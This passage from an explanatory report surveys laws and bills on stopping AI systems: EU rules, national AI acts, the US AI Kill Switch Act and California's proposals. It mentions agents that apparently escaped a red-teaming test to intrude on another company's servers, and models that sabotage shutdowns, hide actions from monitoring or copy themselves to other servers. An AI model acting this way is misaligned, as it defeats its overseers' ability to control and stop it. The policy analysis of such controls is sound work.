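A stop on that scale would also be disruptive. Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, told ITPro that businesses could lose essential processes overnight. The Indian Express (2026) reports concerns that hackers could take over the switch, and that building one into processors could take years. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that the government could act fast enough to stop incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion. He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety.

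Supporters reply that the present arrangements are too slow. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* argues that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system could take hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. ControlAI, which campaigns for such controls, wants governments to have kill switches too. The Hugging Face intrusion supports the point about delay, but a government switch would not have helped much during the four days when nobody knew which company's models to stop.

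Many of the practical objections do not apply to smaller stops. Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organisation, says in *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that stopping AI in one building or data centre could be "trivially easy", for example by cutting the power or internet access. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable within hours shows that a developer can stop serving a model worldwide. However, a developer cannot stop people from running an open-weight model they have already downloaded.

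According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the House bill would require developers to be able to restrict or shut down their own models, and the government could order them to do so in an emergency. It would not create a universal button. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that such a requirement would set an emergency baseline but would not make AI secure by itself. An emergency baseline is a more modest aim than the one many critics attack, although Thierer's worry about minimum standards still applies.

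Perez favours several layers of stops over a single switch, partly because any one of them may fail and partly because some stops cost much less than others. If a stop would avoid $1 billion of harm, halting one company's agents at a cost of $1 million is worthwhile when the probability of that harm exceeds 0.1 percent. Withdrawing one developer's model at a cost of $100 million requires a probability above 10 percent. If shutting down every frontier model cost $2 billion, it would not be worthwhile even if the harm were certain. Small stops can therefore be used earlier, on weaker evidence, provided they reach the system causing the danger.

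The security specialists in IT Brew recommend that companies using agents adopt local controls much like those in the British guidance. These controls would not stop an attack by another company's agent, so companies also need ordinary defences against intruders.

Developers could test the larger stops on a small scale, for example by withdrawing a model from volunteer customers for ten minutes and checking that their fallbacks work. But drills leave open who should have the power to order a real shutdown. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that lawmakers have left this dangerously unclear, and have also not made clear what a switch would turn off or when its use would be justified.

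## What laws and pending bills require

A law on stopping an automated system has to specify whether a stop must exist, who may order it, what evidence justifies it, what happens to unfinished work, and how the system is restarted. European rules for machines cover most of this, but the few binding rules on AI leave much of it open. The most detailed plans for stopping AI are in American proposals that no legislature has enacted.

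### Machines and trading algorithms in the EU

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Its rules on emergency stops, including those on operating modes, reset and restart, closely match ISO's. It does not require emergency stops on hand-held or hand-guided machines, or on machines where one would not reduce the risk. A remote supervisor must be able to stop a self-driving machine, such as a robot tractor, or move it to a safe position.

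The EU requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality." Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. It must also be able to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader or client responsible, which lets it cancel one faulty algorithm's orders without cancelling the rest. Compliance staff must either have access to the function or be able at any time to reach someone who does.

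A firm can cancel only orders that haven't been filled. If an algorithm has sent 1,000 orders and the market has filled 900, the firm can cancel 100 but still owns whatever the other 900 bought. Knight Capital lost its money on trades that had already gone through, so cancelling would have helped only if somebody had done it in the first few minutes. The same regulation also requires automatic limits on orders before they leave the firm, and those would have helped more.

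### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires that people be able to stop high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. Under Article 26(5), the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed.

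These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

The EU AI Act does not define a safe state. If an employer stops its screening software halfway through a pile of applications, some applicants will already have been rejected and the other applications will be unread. Article 14 contains no rule on who handles the unread applications or reviews the rejections. It also covers only high-risk systems, which will exclude many agents. An agent that pays a company's suppliers, for example, is probably not high-risk.

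Perez points out that no public authority may use the stop button. Authorities can only regulate whether a system may be on the market. If a system breaks the rules and presents a risk, they can require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of at most fifteen working days, and can ban it if the operator does not comply. An authority would need to set a much shorter deadline for an agent that makes three payments a minute, though fifteen working days may suit a faulty product.

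The European Commission has a similar power over general-purpose models, which companies use to build agents. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers that sign a voluntary code of practice promise to withhold or withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable, but each provider decides for itself whether the risks are unacceptable.

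### Perez's survey of forty instruments

Perez looked for stop provisions in forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contained a binding requirement:

- the EU AI Act
- California's AI Transparency Act
- two Chinese measures, one on generative AI and one on human-like AI services
- two South Korean framework acts
- Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence

Only the EU, Vietnam and one of the Korean acts provide a way to stop an AI system while it is running. The others mostly suspend a service or someone's use of it. California's act, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence if the customer disables the labels that identify content as AI-generated, which has little to do with a system out of control.

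The count of seven in forty somewhat understates how much the law requires. Eleven of the forty are technical standards, companies' own commitments or international principles, which are not legally binding. Another thirteen are American state laws on companion chatbots, which Perez counted separately. He also left out laws that regulate older activities in which people now use AI, such as vehicle codes. For example, a Texas law on automated vehicles requires the state to suspend or restrict the authorisation of a vehicle that is not in safe operational condition.

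Perez found that none of the seven measures fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may resume. These omissions matter more than the small number of measures. For example, a law that requires only the stop would allow somebody to delete the logs of what an agent had done.

Under South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the science minister may recommend that developers adopt an emergency shutdown, but developers do not have to follow the recommendation. Yet the head of any central government agency may require developers, providers or users to activate one "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", and they must comply unless they have good cause to refuse. An official could therefore order a company to use a function that it never had to build. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency,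 because it is spread across the whole government and no organisation exists to exercise it.

The newer Korean law, the Framework Act on AI, has been in force since January 2026. It lets the minister order a company to end a violation of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. Emergency shutdown appears in the act once, in a provision that funds research into how to build it.

Vietnam's law, which parliament passed in December 2025, more directly requires developers and providers to urgently fix, suspend or withdraw a system after a serious incident. The authorities can also require its suspension or withdrawal.

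### Bills in the US Congress

The United States has no federal law on stopping AI. An executive order of June 2026 did not create one, and Perez found no stop provision in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (2026). Lawmakers have proposed several arrangements, which differ mainly in who would make the decision:

| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Evidence needed | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
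| SB 1047 (California) | The developer | Conditions the developer had to describe in advance | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | The secretary of homeland security | One of several listed types of incident | In a House committee on 26 November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | The developer's own judgement | Fast-track attempt blocked in the Senate on 16 September 2026 |
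| California's 2026 recommendations | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control | No force until the legislature acts |
| SAFE AI Act | The federal government | A serious and immediate danger | Outline published on 19 November 2026 |

The AI Kill Switch Act is the most detailed federal proposal. According to Anadolu, it would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earn at least $500 million a year, and only if the company runs the system for outside customers. It generally would not cover a company that releases an open-weight model for others to run.

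Covered companies would have to be able to switch a model off, refuse new requests, block suspicious accounts, reduce the model's computing power and disable individual capabilities. The secretary would have to choose a measure proportionate to the danger, so an order might begin by disabling only an agent's ability to run code.

Some of the bill's triggers are easy to verify but apply only after serious harm, such as ten deaths or $100 million in damage from conduct the developer did not intend. Others could apply early enough to prevent harm, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown or hiding its actions from monitoring, but officials would depend heavily on evidence held by the company. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have 15 days to report an incident. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face could be long over by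 then.

The bill covers what happens after an order better than most of the laws in Perez's survey. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where possible and confirm that it had complied. It might also have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Federal officials could check compliance through audits and inspections.

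It might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast reports that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The Hugging Face intrusion began inside such a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. A lawyer could argue that the agents left the test once they broke into another company's servers, but Congress could remove the doubt by covering any test in which a system escapes the test's boundaries.

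Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, and wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it isn't, a member will have to reintroduce it in a later Congress. House Democrats elected Lieu to their leadership in November, which may help him if that happens.

The AI Emergency Button Act, from the Republican senator John Kennedy, would require a kill switch on any advanced model sold in the United States but leave the decision to use it to the company. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and another Republican, Rand Paul, objected. A single objection blocks such a request, so the result does not show how the Senate would vote. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected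 the proposal because it would cause further delay.

The SAFE AI Act exists only as an outline. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, argues that a "serious and immediate danger" is a judgement rather than a measurement, and that a shutdown power is of little use if nobody has tested the procedure. The criticism is fair, though the outline may leave the triggers to the bill itself.

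### California's vetoed bill and its new proposals

California's legislature passed SB 1047 two years before the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, which meant stopping their training and every running copy the developer controlled. Copies held by others were exempt because the developer could not reach them.

The bill also required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure when carrying it out. The concern is sensible, but weighing it during the shutdown conflicts with ISO's rule that a person pressing an emergency stop should not have to consider the effects. A developer could satisfy both by working out beforehand which hospitals or power companies rely on the model and preparing a replacement for them.

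Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*, attributes the veto mainly to Newsom's objection that the bill targeted all large models regardless of their risk. In 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety plans and report certain incidents.

On 18 September 2026, Newsom returned to the idea of a kill switch in an executive order. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order only asked state agencies for recommendations, so it does not oblige any company to build a kill switch. The proposals it put to the agencies included a switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would continually verify, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order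 to Rein in AI*. Independent verification would be a stronger check than a company's own assurance.

The agencies' report came out in November. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, describes the plan for stopping a model. Developers would prepare with their cloud providers to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent testers would regularly check that a model could not resist the shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The developer would act first, and the state would step in only if the developer could not or would not contain a grave danger. According to the report, however, models already running on outside servers would be hard to disable.

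Under the plan, a state order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then challenge it in court. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate and update its guidance.

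Lifting an order when the danger has passed partly addresses the question of when a system may restart, but it is less demanding than the conditions for returning the 737 MAX to service. A model that is no longer attacking anyone may still have the fault that made it attack. The investigation would be more useful if the developer had to correct any faults identified before returning the model to full use.

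CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the recommendations would also shorten the deadline for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours. Legislators could propose bills starting 7 December 2026. Newsom's term is ending, but Al Bayan reports that his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, intends to work with the legislature on the plan.

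### Objections to government stop orders

The most serious worry is that officials will misuse the power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that the AI Kill Switch Act was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency. One of its triggers, a system pursuing a goal its developer never intended, is broad enough to cover many ordinary malfunctions. Moran's general answer, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), is that AI should keep advancing but people must keep the ability to control it. Lieu argues that the government needs clear authority and a clear process.

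Fable's abrupt withdrawal in June supports Lieu on this point, because it happened without a kill switch law. According to Perez, the government never published its order or stated the legal basis. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A law with listed triggers and a right to challenge an order would give a company more protection than it had in June, as long as the government could not go back to using export controls.

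If a judge had to approve every shutdown order first, a dangerous model could keep running during the hearing. California's plan avoids that delay, but a mistaken order would keep a safe model offline until a court intervened. An expiry date would limit that damage, as it does for the Environmental Protection Agency's emergency orders.

Paul objected mainly to the disruption a kill switch might cause, and asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions. The AI Kill Switch Act would not require that, since few systems are expensive and profitable enough to qualify. But the doctors' software might depend on a model that does qualify, and it could stop working when that model did. The bill's provision for backups addresses this risk, as does the rule in both the bill and California's plan that officials should try milder measures first. Neither provision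 protects a clinic whose software has never been tested with the backup.

Critics also warn that hackers could take over a kill switch. The AI Kill Switch Act reduces this danger by giving the Department of Homeland Security no access to developers' servers, so breaking into the department would not be enough to turn off a model. A hacker might still forge a shutdown order, but the company could guard against this by checking that the order is authentic. It would be harder to guard against someone who tricked a model into behaving as if it had escaped control, to get officials to order a shutdown.
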